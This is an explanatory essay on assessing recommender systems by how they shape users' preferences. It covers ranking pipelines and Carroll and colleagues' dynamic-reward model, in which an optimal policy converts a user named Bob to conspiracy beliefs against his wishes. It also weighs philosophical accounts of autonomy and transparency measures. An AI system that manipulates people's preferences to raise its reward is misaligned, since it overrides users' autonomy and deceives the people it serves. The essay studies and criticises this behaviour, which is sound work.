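# Judging recommender systems by how they influence users instead of by how well they fit preferences

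## How a recommender changes the preferences it is scored on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting the user's reactions. Recommenders fill the feeds on Facebook, TikTok and X, and suggest films on Netflix, songs on Spotify and products on Amazon. Unlike search engines, they can work without a query. This is useful for news because, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) points out, users cannot ask for events they do not yet know about.

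A recommender is usually judged by fit, meaning how well its output matches what users want. But what users want changes, partly because of what they see, and the recommender determines much of what they see. It could therefore score well either by serving users well or by changing their wants into ones that are easier to satisfy. Some researchers have concluded that fit is the wrong measure, or at least not enough, and that a recommender should also be judged by how it influences people.

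### From candidates to a feed

No platform can carefully score every post for every user, so a recommender starts by cutting down the pool. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a typical sequence. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, and candidate selection reduces what is left, possibly millions of items, to about 500 that the user might like. Ranking scores each of these, and a last pass adjusts the order, for example when one account has taken all the top places. The number of candidates varies by platform. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, report that X gathers about 1,700 posts for its For You timeline.

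The ranking step is mostly a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt X's algorithm from the code that the company released in 2023. In that version a neural network estimates, for each candidate post, the probability p that the user will like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight w and adds up the results:

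S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. So a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would get 0.05 points for the like and 0.135 for the reply. The probabilities are forecasts, which can be right or wrong, while the weights reflect the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. The platform can change the weights at will. In those that X published in August 2026, a reply counts for 5.0. Such formulas often subtract points too, so it would be wrong to say that platforms rank only by engagement. Brown's simplified example includes penalties for clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts.

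The system then uses the user's response to update its predictions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that gives some idea of how much this step matters. The platform ran a campaign to get users to stop watching and go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking scores of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Among the randomly chosen users who got the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

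Luo and colleagues think that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data on how much they would like it. The campaign supplied that data, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity content. On this reading, the users' tastes stayed the same and the system's estimates of them improved. This fits the shifts in later feeds that the experiment recorded. However, someone who always liked celebrity videos but was never shown them would have a viewing history much like that of someone who came to like them during the campaign.

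### Which preferences, and who made them?

"What users want" could mean at least three things. Revealed preferences are what an observer infers from people's choices, such as what they click on or how long they watch. Stated preferences are what people say they want. Reflective preferences are the ones a person approves of after thinking about them. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describes these as second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another hour of videos.

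The preferences people state can easily differ from those their behavior reveals. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) gave young adults one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and counted their engagements. It also had them divide a budget of coins among types of content, with more coins meaning "show me more like this". The study focused on participants who engaged with low-quality news in the feed but gave it one coin or none.

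Any of the three can serve as a preference-based target, meaning a goal that scores a recommender by how well its output fits what users want. The designer can score against a click, a survey answer or a considered verdict, and there is a decent argument for each. Behavioural data are plentiful and record what people do rather than what they say they do, which is why the large platforms converged on them, according to *Agentic AI* (2026). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that much of the technical literature goes further and presumes that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one they find most rewarding. Defenders of stated preferences reply that cognitive biases make clicks an imperfect proxy for interest, a point that *Compass* (2026) makes about social media feeds. Survey answers can be hasty too, so it seems natural to prefer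 what the person would stand behind after some thought.

All of these targets face the endogeneity problem, because the system helps produce the preferences that people then use to judge it. Those preferences are therefore not an independent standard. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that if success just means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that respects its users can look the same as one that gets their compliance by shaping what they want. Using surveys instead of clicks, or reflection instead of surveys, does not remove the problem, since people reflect with values the system may already have shaped. The problem would arise even if the developers had good intentions.

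The evidence on how much recommenders shift preferences in practice is mixed. Li and Gao cite a 2013 finding by Adomavicius and colleagues that recommendations act as anchors, pulling people's own ratings towards whatever the system predicted. This is a direct example of endogeneity, because a five-star prediction that is too high partly causes the rating that makes it look accurate. But they also cite work by Nyhan and colleagues (2023), who reduced the like-minded content in people's Facebook feeds and found no measurable change in attitudes. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes a theoretical model by Rossi and colleagues (2021), with a single user and two articles at opposite extremes of a topic. In that model, recommendations make the user's opinion more extreme and more extreme opinions increase engagement, creating a self-reinforcing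 loop. Because the model is so simple, it shows that the mechanism is coherent but doesn't establish that it is common.

Even if the effects are small, the problem of principle remains as long as they are possible and the score cannot detect them.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine making a series of choices. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of the next state for each state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. The reward function stays fixed throughout, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

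Their *dynamic-reward* version adds one ingredient, θ (theta), which stands for the person's evaluative state: preferences, but also beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how they would rate what the system does. Each θ comes with its own reward function. And θ sits inside the part of the model that the system's actions can change, so the rule for what happens next becomes

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

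the probability of moving to a new world state s′ and a new evaluative state θ′, given the current ones and the action a. One and the same step can now get different scores, depending on which θ does the scoring. The model says nothing about which θ that should be.

Their main example has a user, Bob, and a system with two options at each step. It can show Bob conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which keeps him in his original state or lets him return to it. In each state, Bob rates the two options as follows.

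| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| By Bob's changed preferences | +100 | −100 |

Original Bob would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob would want the system always to show it, even if he lost interest. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*. Someone therefore has to choose which preferences to score policies by before the model can recommend one.

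Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to maximize a cumulative reward) come closest to this rule, because the reward is typically a click or other engagement from the user as they are at that moment.

The first piece of conspiracy content scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences. It also changes those preferences, so each later piece scores +100. Over H steps, a recommender that shows him conspiracy content at every step scores −100 + 100(H − 1), while one that does nothing scores 10H.

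| Steps | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

With two steps, doing nothing still scores higher than influencing Bob, by 20 to 0. With three or more steps, influencing him scores higher, and its lead grows by 90 with each additional step. The optimal policy is then to convert Bob immediately, against his wishes, and keep him converted.

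The result does not depend on these exact figures. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for a class of cases in which a person has two possible selves and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the changed person's long-run average score can exceed the best average available without changing them, then over a long enough period every optimal policy under this rule brings about the change.

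Someone could accept the numbers and argue that conversion may be good for Bob if converted Bob really is that pleased. Carroll and colleagues respond that the rule adds up the marks of different selves as if they came from a common scale, which is a contested assumption. The marks are also meant to be the kind of ratings a system would get by asking Bob, in each state, to rate its actions, so they do not measure how well his life is going.

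Having the system plan less far ahead only partly solves the problem. A system that looked only one step ahead would leave original Bob alone, but if it started with Bob after his conversion, it would keep feeding him conspiracies (+100 against −100). Short horizons can also create new problems. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait brings an immediate reward but erodes users' trust later, so a one-step planner serves clickbait and a system with a longer horizon does not.

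**Bob's initial self.** Another option is to have original Bob rate every step. Doing nothing now scores +10 each time and conspiracy content −100, so the system leaves him alone. This result seems right only because Bob started in the state that most readers favour. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same rule makes it show him conspiracy content permanently. If he later stops being one by chance, the optimal policy is to turn him back into one, whatever he now says. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since converted Bob will confirm his preferences.

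Serving a user's initial preferences does not reliably protect even the user's initial self. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him to become one. He hates it, but the assistant keeps him at it because his initial self would have approved.

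**Bob's final self.** This rule lets whoever Bob is at the end score the whole history, on the grounds that people often judge things better in hindsight. It is the most permissive of the rules. Conversion now scores higher after a single step, by 100 to 10, because the −100 from the Bob who objected no longer counts. Over three steps the totals are 300 and 30. A platform would be using something like this rule if it asked its users at the end of a year whether they were glad of what it had shown them, and took a yes as proof of good service.

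Some proposals that look more careful have the same problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest requiring a system to meet a standard of "reflective endorsement", under which the person must not look back on events with more than a set amount of dissatisfaction. But they assess this from the person's last preference state, and Bob is not dissatisfied after his conversion. This standard is one of several constraints in their proposal, and they intend others to guard against manipulation.

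Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each one either rewards influence that seems undesirable in at least one case or is so cautious that it prevents the system from doing much of what would be useful. Objectives that limit influence relative to a baseline policy, which can be another system or no system at all, are usually too cautious.

### The same numbers, a welcome change

Maybe this overcomplicates an easy case. Most people would say that original Bob's preferences are the ones that should count, so why not write that into the objective?

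In a second story, a woman called Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can either do nothing or nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and does not want it.

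Diana's case has the same states, actions, payoffs and rule for moving between states as Bob's, and only the labels differ. Any general scoring rule based only on the mathematical structure must therefore recommend matching actions in both cases. A recommender that follows such a rule will get Diana off the couch only if it would also turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. So if Bob's original self and Diana's energised self are the ones to listen to, no such rule gets both cases right.

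The argument requires only that a reasonable person could judge the two cases differently, because the formal model cannot represent whatever they would base that judgement on. It holds even if we are unsure about Diana, as Carroll and colleagues are. They allow that she may have every right to be left in peace.

One objection is that the model is incomplete and should include anything relevant that distinguishes Bob from Diana. Carroll and colleagues accept that this would help in principle, but doubt that anyone could elicit all the relevant information in practice, especially for a social media feed, where nearly everything the system shows may nudge people towards some hobby, holiday or political party. It is easy to handcraft the right answer for Bob, but hard to find an objective that works for millions of preference changes that nobody has examined.

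The objection is still useful because it draws attention to how preferences change. Before taking sides on Bob and Diana, one would want to know how each change came about, as well as whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether exercise is good for Diana. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which deals with moral judgements that shift over time, similarly concludes that whether an AI system should follow a person's changed preferences depends on the mechanism behind the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that people in their model cannot directly express preferences about how their own preferences change. They think letting people do so might help to capture legitimacy and autonomy.

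### Judging the process

The alternative is to examine the influence that led to the resulting preferences, as well as whether they are satisfied. This approach borrows from procedural autonomy, the philosophical view that a preference is a person's own if it was formed in the right way, whatever its content. For recommenders, four conditions can define "the right way".

The *transparency condition* holds if the user can find out that the system is influencing them, how, and toward what. Diana presumably knows that her trainer is meant to make her exercise, whereas Bob may have no idea that his feed is steering him. The *control condition* holds if the user can change what the system shows by actions that are available, understandable and effective, so a mute button that Diana cannot find, or that does nothing, would not count. The *reversibility condition* holds if the user can undo both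 the system's model of them and its effects on them with reasonable effort. Bob's feed might erase his viewing history in a second, but he could still hold the beliefs he picked up from watching. The *reasons-responsiveness condition* holds if the user's choices under the system's influence still vary with the reasons for and against them. For example, Diana would skip the workout if she had hurt her knee, and Bob would drop a theory if someone showed him that its evidence was forged.

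## What makes a preference a person's own

Philosophers debated implanted preferences long before recommender systems existed. Such preferences threaten what philosophers call autonomy, or self-government, which they distinguish from freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom concerns whether people can act as they want, while autonomy concerns whether the wants that move them are independent and authentic. Bob, whose feed turned him into a conspiracy theorist, is free to close the app at any time, but his wish to keep it open may not really be his own.

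Every want has causes outside the person, such as parents, friends and advertising, so a theory of autonomy cannot disqualify a want just for having such causes. It also should not set a standard that few adults meet, because autonomy is supposed to protect ordinary people from well-meaning interference. Most theories combine competence conditions, such as self-control and the ability to reason, with authenticity conditions, which have caused most of the difficulties and concern how a particular desire relates to the person who has it.

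### Wanting to want

The modern debate began in the 1970s with Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Frankfurt started from second-order desires, such as a smoker's wish not to want a cigarette. He gave most weight to *second-order volitions*, which are wishes that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats addicts wants to feel a craving for the drug to understand the patients better, but does not want to act on it, so the doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. On Frankfurt's account, a desire is a person's own when the person identifies with it wholeheartedly at this higher level.

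This fits a common complaint about feeds. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning while wishing they would stop resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on his craving against his will. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) that let people set phone screen-time limits that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who join such a study may be unusually keen to cut down, but the experiment did measure a gap between what they did and what they wanted to want.

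Frankfurt's account has trouble with people who feel no such gap. It implies that an addict who does not object to his addiction governs himself, even if he could not stop. Frankfurt also held that it does not matter where higher-order desires came from, so someone hypnotized into both having a craving and wholeheartedly approving of it would still be autonomous. Converted Bob, who wants conspiracy videos and is glad that he wants them, clearly counts as autonomous too.

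Gary Watson raised a related problem in 1975. If a first-order desire needs the approval of a second-order one, the second-order desire seems to need approval too, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that the series can stop when a person commits to a desire without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. That is a fair description of how people make up their minds, but a thorough manipulator would remove the reservations too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes the resulting puzzle. If the series ends in something the person never endorsed, their autonomy seems to rest on something that is not autonomous.

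Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife is harder for a defender of Frankfurt to dismiss than hypnosis, which is rare enough that they might accept a few odd verdicts about it. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women are men's equals in mind and body, but she thinks her role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it. As the philosopher Andrea Westlund points out, the wife seems to identify with her deference as wholeheartedly as anyone could.

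Many readers still feel that someone else is running her life, but an upbringing that rewards girls for giving way could produce the same result without anyone planning it. A recommender can also change people without anyone intending it, so she is a better model of its users than the hypnotist's victim is.

### How the desire came about

If the present structure of someone's desires cannot settle whether a preference is their own, their history may help. Dworkin defined autonomy as authenticity plus procedural independence. The authenticity condition resembles Frankfurt's account. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them. Procedural independence requires that this identification come about without hypnosis, manipulation or anything else that subverts a person's ability to reflect.

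This deals with the hypnotist, but it doesn't settle which influences subvert reflection and which improve it. School is presumably fine and subliminal messages are not, but a video that starts by itself is harder to classify, as is a ranking formula that has learned which headlines a person cannot resist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), an account that only lists the bad influences is incomplete because it doesn't explain why those influences threaten self-government and others do not.

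John Christman's solution, published in 1991, was to let the person decide. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out his conditions, which come to roughly this. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- they did not resist its development while paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
- their lack of resistance was not due to something that inhibits self-reflection;
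- the reflection involved is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose that a few weeks into Bob's conversion, someone had shown him a log of how the system recommended one video about a faked moon landing and, after he watched it to the end, recommended forty more. His new interest is his own if he would have let the system continue and was thinking clearly at the time, but not if he would have told it to stop. The requirement that he be thinking clearly rules out cases like hypnosis, where the victim doesn't resist because the hypnosis has disabled his ability to.

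Bob's verdict can depend on when he sees the log. Christman's 1991 test depends on whether Bob would have resisted while the desire was developing. Christman later asked instead whether people would feel alienated from a desire if they reflected now on its history, either by judging it negatively or by recoiling from it emotionally. Halfway through his conversion, Bob might have objected to something he is grateful for once it is complete. The test therefore faces a milder version of the choice between initial and final selves, which Carroll and colleagues could not settle with their formal model.

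Christman conceded that hypothetical tests are awkward, since what someone would have said can depend on irrelevant things, such as their mood that day. A platform could avoid some of the guesswork by showing a sample of users how their recent interests developed and recording how many objected. That would be much closer to Christman's test than a satisfaction survey, which normally leaves out that history.

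He also conceded that people can judge a desire and its origins differently. Someone might love playing the piano but hate how their teacher made them learn. It would be strange to conclude that their love of the piano is not their own. Likewise, a listener who discovers that her taste for jazz began with a streaming company's experiment could be furious with the company and still like jazz.

*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola, 2023) distinguishes *descriptive autonomy*, which is having the features that make someone self-governing, from *normative autonomy*, which is the right to be treated as a self-governing person. Designing a misleading campaign for a website violates its users' normative autonomy even if they are too experienced to fall for it. The jazz listener might have the same kind of complaint. She can say that the company treated her badly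 without disowning what she now likes. Someone applying a process standard can therefore condemn a method of influence without showing that the resulting preferences are inauthentic, which is hard to show.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Christman's test involves telling people about the process, and Ben Colburn explains in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) why it matters that they did not know about it. He begins with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides he did not want them anyway. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to the options they have.

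For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for yourself what is valuable and living by that decision. He calls an influence *covert* if it explains a preference in a way that the person must be unaware of. The fox cannot think "I dislike these grapes because I can't reach them" and still sincerely dislike them, so his dislike is not something he decided for himself. By contrast, someone who deliberately trains themselves to want less knows what they are doing, and Colburn thinks such character planning can make a person more autonomous. If tired Diana had asked her AI trainer in advance to nudge her off the couch, her later enthusiasm for exercise would look like character planning.

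Colburn's definition is strict, which is useful for recommenders because users are unaware of nearly everything these systems do. It separates influences that users merely don't know about from those that depend on users not knowing. A woman who likes a song because an app has played it to her twenty times can find this out and still like it. A man who believes the whole town is furious about a new road, because his feed showed him only the furious people, will probably drop the belief when he learns why he has it.

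These accounts all deal with changes that have taken place. In her essays on the "value change problem" (2023), Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in values by how they come about, and warns that AI systems could prevent legitimate changes as well as cause illegitimate ones. For example, a feed that keeps showing a 25-year-old what he liked at 15 implants no new desire, so there is nothing to which Dworkin's, Christman's and Colburn's tests could apply. But he may never come across the book or the argument that would have changed his mind.

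### Should some preferences be ruled out?

Paul Benson objected to Christman's test with the case of an eighteen-year-old student. She does well in her studies and has many friends, but often feels bad about herself because she does not have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money trying to get it. She has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her appearance. Benson doubted that she would have resisted if she had watched this happen, because the norm is so deeply ingrained. She would presumably have seen it as learning how to look nice. Benson wrote in 1991, but the same worry applies to a teenager whose feed is full of beauty videos.

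Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all give procedural accounts of autonomy, which set no limits on what a person may want. Substantive accounts add requirements about values. Natalie Stoljar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, has argued that preferences based on false and oppressive norms of femininity are not autonomous, however carefully a woman reflects on them. Hill himself thinks the Deferential Wife makes a moral mistake because she fails to respect herself as an equal. These are *strong* substantive accounts because they rule out some preferences.

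Benson's later view is *weakly* substantive. It requires people to have a certain attitude to themselves, but it does not rule out any preference. He imagines an excitable, passionate woman whose husband is a doctor. The husband treats her temperament as a sign of mental instability, and she comes to believe him because she trusts him and the medical establishment behind him. She can still reason well, and she does not resist the change. But she has lost the sense that she is competent to answer for her own conduct, and Benson thinks this is enough to undermine her autonomy.

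A recommender could plausibly cause the same sort of damage. According to a leaked Facebook strategy document that Brown mentions, the company could work out when young people felt "useless" or "a failure". If a feed used such moments to show them things that deepened the feeling, it would, on Benson's view, make them less able to govern themselves, even if it implanted no preference.

The main advantage of proceduralists' neutrality about content is that it leaves room for people to disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They say this limits their education and movement, but they also value the modesty and standing it gives them. A strong substantive account might imply that their choice is not really theirs. The philosopher Uma Narayan warns against treating such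 women as dupes. Neutrality also keeps self-rule separate from choosing rightly, so nobody can override a person's decisions just because they think those decisions are mistaken.

The drawback is that the Deferential Wife and the student may both count as autonomous, along with anyone else whose surroundings have taught them to want too little. Also, if people can exercise autonomy in pursuit of worthless or degrading ends, it is less clear why others should respect it by not intervening.

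Some neutral accounts try to reduce this problem. Marilyn Friedman allows that a woman who chooses subservience can be autonomous if the choice reflects her deepest commitments, but considers her less autonomous than someone who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Westlund says that an autonomous person must be ready to answer other people's criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One is willing to engage with outside challenges, though they don't convince her, and the other is not. Westlund considers only the first autonomous, although both want the same things. Stoljar replies that people who have fully embraced an oppressive norm are often very good at defending it.

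For recommenders, neutrality seems to be the better default. A content rule would in practice require a company or a government to list the wants that do not count as the user's own. A rule strict enough to exclude the student's beauty videos could easily exclude a Pirzadi woman's religious ones. But the four conditions on influence (transparency, control, reversibility and reasons-responsiveness) are procedural, so a feed might meet all of them and leave the student exactly as she is.

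### Turning autonomy into a design requirement

Engineers need a more precise criterion than "wholehearted". Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, complained that researchers had mathematical definitions of fairness and privacy but not of autonomy, and proposed borrowing a measure from psychology. Self-determination theory treats autonomy, competence and relatedness as basic psychological needs, and defines autonomy as having flexibility and control over processes and outcomes. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires such as the Index of Autonomous Functioning, which covers whether people's actions fit who they are, whether they take an interest in their own experience, and how far they resist control by others.

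The index measures a personal trait, but Varshney suggests averaging the scores over a population of users to assess a recommender. Designers could then train the system on the scores. Varshney did not test the idea in this position paper. People choose their platforms, so a high average might show only that independent-minded people like a certain app. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a feed would help with that. A harder problem is that the questionnaire measures how autonomous people think they are. The Deferential Wife might well report that her actions fit who she is, and training on the scores would reward a system for making its users feel autonomous, whether or not they were.

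Varshney also argues that recommenders deprive people of liberty because they exert a controlling influence. That seems hasty, since every theory of autonomy needs a way to distinguish influence from control. The complaint about consent is more convincing, because users often face a take-it-or-leave-it choice, and agreeing under those terms is weak evidence that they accept what the recommender does.

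del Valle and Lara (2023), in *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, take their definition from philosophy instead. They start from a procedural account and divide autonomy into competence and authenticity. They then apply Value Sensitive Design, a method for building ethical values into technology, to produce a value hierarchy. A hierarchy of this kind has a value at the top, more specific norms below it, and concrete design requirements at the bottom, so that a designer can trace each feature back to the value it is meant to serve. They try theirs out on an imaginary recommender.

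Distinguishing competence from authenticity is useful because either can fail without the other. An app that keeps playing videos to an exhausted user at 3 a.m. may be exploiting her weakened self-control, even if every video matches tastes she endorses. This is a problem of competence, and a time limit might fix it. If a well-rested, thoughtful user's interests shift over a year for reasons she would reject, the problem is authenticity, and a time limit would do little to fix it.

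Both parts concern the individual, and some would add a social part. In *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, Tiribelli argues that people debating health apps too often equate autonomy with control over personal information. Tiribelli thinks autonomy also requires social recognition, which is close to Benson's point about the doctor's wife. A patient could control all her data and still learn from using an app not to trust her own judgement.

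Brown goes further into what authenticity would require of a social media feed. One part of his account is *volitional alignment*, Frankfurt's idea that people should act on desires they endorse. The other is *self-understanding*, which means knowing what those desires are, or learning enough about yourself to form good ones. Brown thinks current recommenders undermine volitional alignment by design, because they learn mostly from behaviour. If a user scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds, the system records the same twelve seconds whether he enjoyed the video, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it, or stopped because his spouse started talking to him.

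Brown concludes that a recommender could hardly serve people's second-order desires without asking about them. It could use surveys, let people choose a ranking service from an outside provider, or let them say what they want in conversation. He admits that many users see little value in the controls they already have.

His argument about self-understanding is more surprising because it counts in favour of recommenders. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". A friend might have prompted the same thought, but a viewing history can reveal something that friends miss because they see only part of a person.

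Recommendations can also mislead users about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, whose feed fills up with posts for conservative Muslim women. The system chose the posts because she lives in a part of London with many Muslim residents, but she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and limits contact with her relatives to counter this. An explanation such as "people like you enjoyed this" would not have helped her, because she needed to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain which similarities they rely on.

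Brown's two aims are in some tension. With complete control over what she saw, House would probably never have asked for sapphic music. Brown suggests controls that also reveal how the system groups people. A survey might tell users that they often engage with posts popular among LGBTQ+ people and ask if they would like more. This would preserve the chance of discovery and perhaps avoid the stagnation that concerns Ammann. It would also show users a guess about their sexuality, which some will not welcome.

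### Where the four conditions get their support

The transparency condition follows most directly from Colburn. If an influence works only because the person is unaware of it, revealing it either removes the influence or shows that it was not covert in his sense. Christman's test also supports the condition, since people cannot object to a process they have no way to discover. Users need an account of how the system is changing what they want, but neither argument requires a platform to publish its code. Farah's case shows how specific that account may have to be.

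Dworkin's account of autonomy supports the control condition because it includes being able to ask whether one identifies with a desire and whether one would rather override it. A user who decides she wants to be less interested in celebrity gossip has little chance if the system shows her more of it after each lapse. Frankfurt's account alone would not justify the condition, because on his account a contented user whose feed happens to match her second-order desires is autonomous without any controls. But since, as Brown points out, behaviour does not reveal those desires, a match would be largely luck unless she could tell the system about them.

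In a separate tradition, John Fischer, Mark Ravizza and others hold that people govern themselves only if their motives, or the processes behind them, respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they do. Susan Wolf gives the example of JoJo, whose father, a sadistic tyrant, raised him to share his values, which JoJo fully endorses. Wolf denies that JoJo is free, because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. These arguments give solid support to reasons-responsiveness as a condition, although Frankfurt's followers would reject it and philosophers disagree about which reasons count.

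Reversibility has the weakest support of the four. None of these accounts requires that people be able to go back to what they wanted before. Christman's test is about how a desire arose, so a desire that someone will never lose can still pass it. The view closest to supporting reversibility is that self-government requires a capacity for self-transformation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy describes as being able to change your mind when you discover good reason to. But people can change their minds without returning to an earlier preference. Strict followers of Frankfurt reject even the self-transformation requirement, because they think people can act autonomously on desires so central to their identity that they could not possibly will to resist them.

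A permanent change in what people want doesn't seem to make their new preferences any less their own. Having a child or learning to read can cause such a change, and people generally still regard the resulting preferences as theirs.

Reversibility is easier to defend as a kind of insurance. A platform usually cannot tell whether a user would have objected to a change, and a wrong guess does less harm if the user can undo it. Because this argument is about risk, it weakens as one becomes surer that the change came about properly. The half of the condition that requires helping users recover their former tastes or beliefs depends almost entirely on this argument. The other half, letting users erase the system's profile of them, is already a form of control, so the arguments for control support it too.

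## Whether users can see the influence

In 2014 Facebook began telling users why they were seeing particular adverts, and in 2019 it did the same for ordinary posts. Sethuraman (2019) wrote in *Why Am I Seeing This?* that the tool for posts was the first time the company had built information about ranking directly into the app. TikTok has since added its own explanations.

A platform can offer buttons like these without meeting the transparency condition. Much depends on which facts it discloses.

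### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose that Bob's video app wanted to be open with him. It could tell him any of four things.

| What the app discloses | What Bob might read |
|---|---|
| That it personalises the ranking | "We choose these videos for you." |
| Which signals drove an item | "Because you watched *Was the Moon Landing Faked?*" |
| What the system optimises | "We rank videos by how long we expect you to watch." |
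| How Bob has changed | "In March, 2% of your viewing was about conspiracies. Now it is 41%, and most of those videos came from our recommendations." |

Bob learns very little from a notice that the app personalises the ranking, partly because the amount of personalisation differs from person to person. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) found this variation using data from real users and automated accounts. In news apps, both personalisation and editors' choices determine what a reader sees, as Tintarev, Knijnenburg and Willemsen point out in *Measuring the benefit of increased transparency and control in news recommendation*, so she can't tell from a general notice which of them put a story on her screen.

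An item explanation, such as "Because you watched X", gives the signals behind one recommendation. It can be accurate and still leave out everything else in the table. It can also mislead when the system recommended X in the first place. Each notice Bob gets traces the next video to the last one he watched, and none shows that the app had recommended the first moon-landing video. If he read forty of them in a row, he would probably conclude that the app was only responding to his choices.

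A company can tell users what its recommender system optimizes for, as X did when it published its ranking weights. Meta partly did so in 2023 with 22 "system cards", which, according to Fortune (2023), give insight into the ranking systems and predictions behind Facebook and Instagram. Because this information is the same for every user, Bob could learn from it that the app is designed to keep him watching, but not how it has influenced him.

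The last row of the table is the relevant one for preference shift, since a change in what someone wants only shows up over time. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" tool comes fairly close to what that row describes. NDTV reports that it lists the topics the app has inferred a user cares about. The list covers only one moment, but a user who saved it every month would have a rough history.

The history would be hard to interpret, though. When the short-video platform in Luo and colleagues' experiment started recommending more celebrity videos, it had probably detected a taste users already had rather than created a new one. A new topic on Bob's list could have arisen either way. Comparing what the app offered him with what he searched for unprompted would help, because it would show which changed first. Even then, Bob might have picked up his theories from a colleague. A platform can estimate its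 average influence by giving randomly chosen users a different feed, but it cannot observe what Bob would have wanted without its influence.

Even an imperfect record would let people apply Christman's test to their own recent interests, which they can hardly do from item explanations.

### When the explanation is not the reason

An item explanation can also be wrong about why the item was recommended. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Yao, Wang and Li, 2022) examines the common kind that shows users similar items from their history. Separate software can pick these items by comparing, say, genres or descriptions, without consulting the model that made the recommendation. This makes such explanations easy to add to any recommender, but it also means that Bob may be shown a film that he watched and that resembles the new one, even though it had no effect on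 the ranking.

An explanation is *faithful* if the ranking depended on the signals it cites. Yao and colleagues test this by deleting the cited items from the user's history, retraining the model, and ranking everything again. The explanation passes if the recommended item is no longer first. They also measure the gap in predicted score between the recommended item and the highest-scoring other item in the new ranking. Suppose a film originally scored 0.80 and the next film scored 0.60, and retraining changes only the first film's score. A drop to 0.55 would show that the cited items made the difference, while a drop to 0.78 would show that they hardly mattered.

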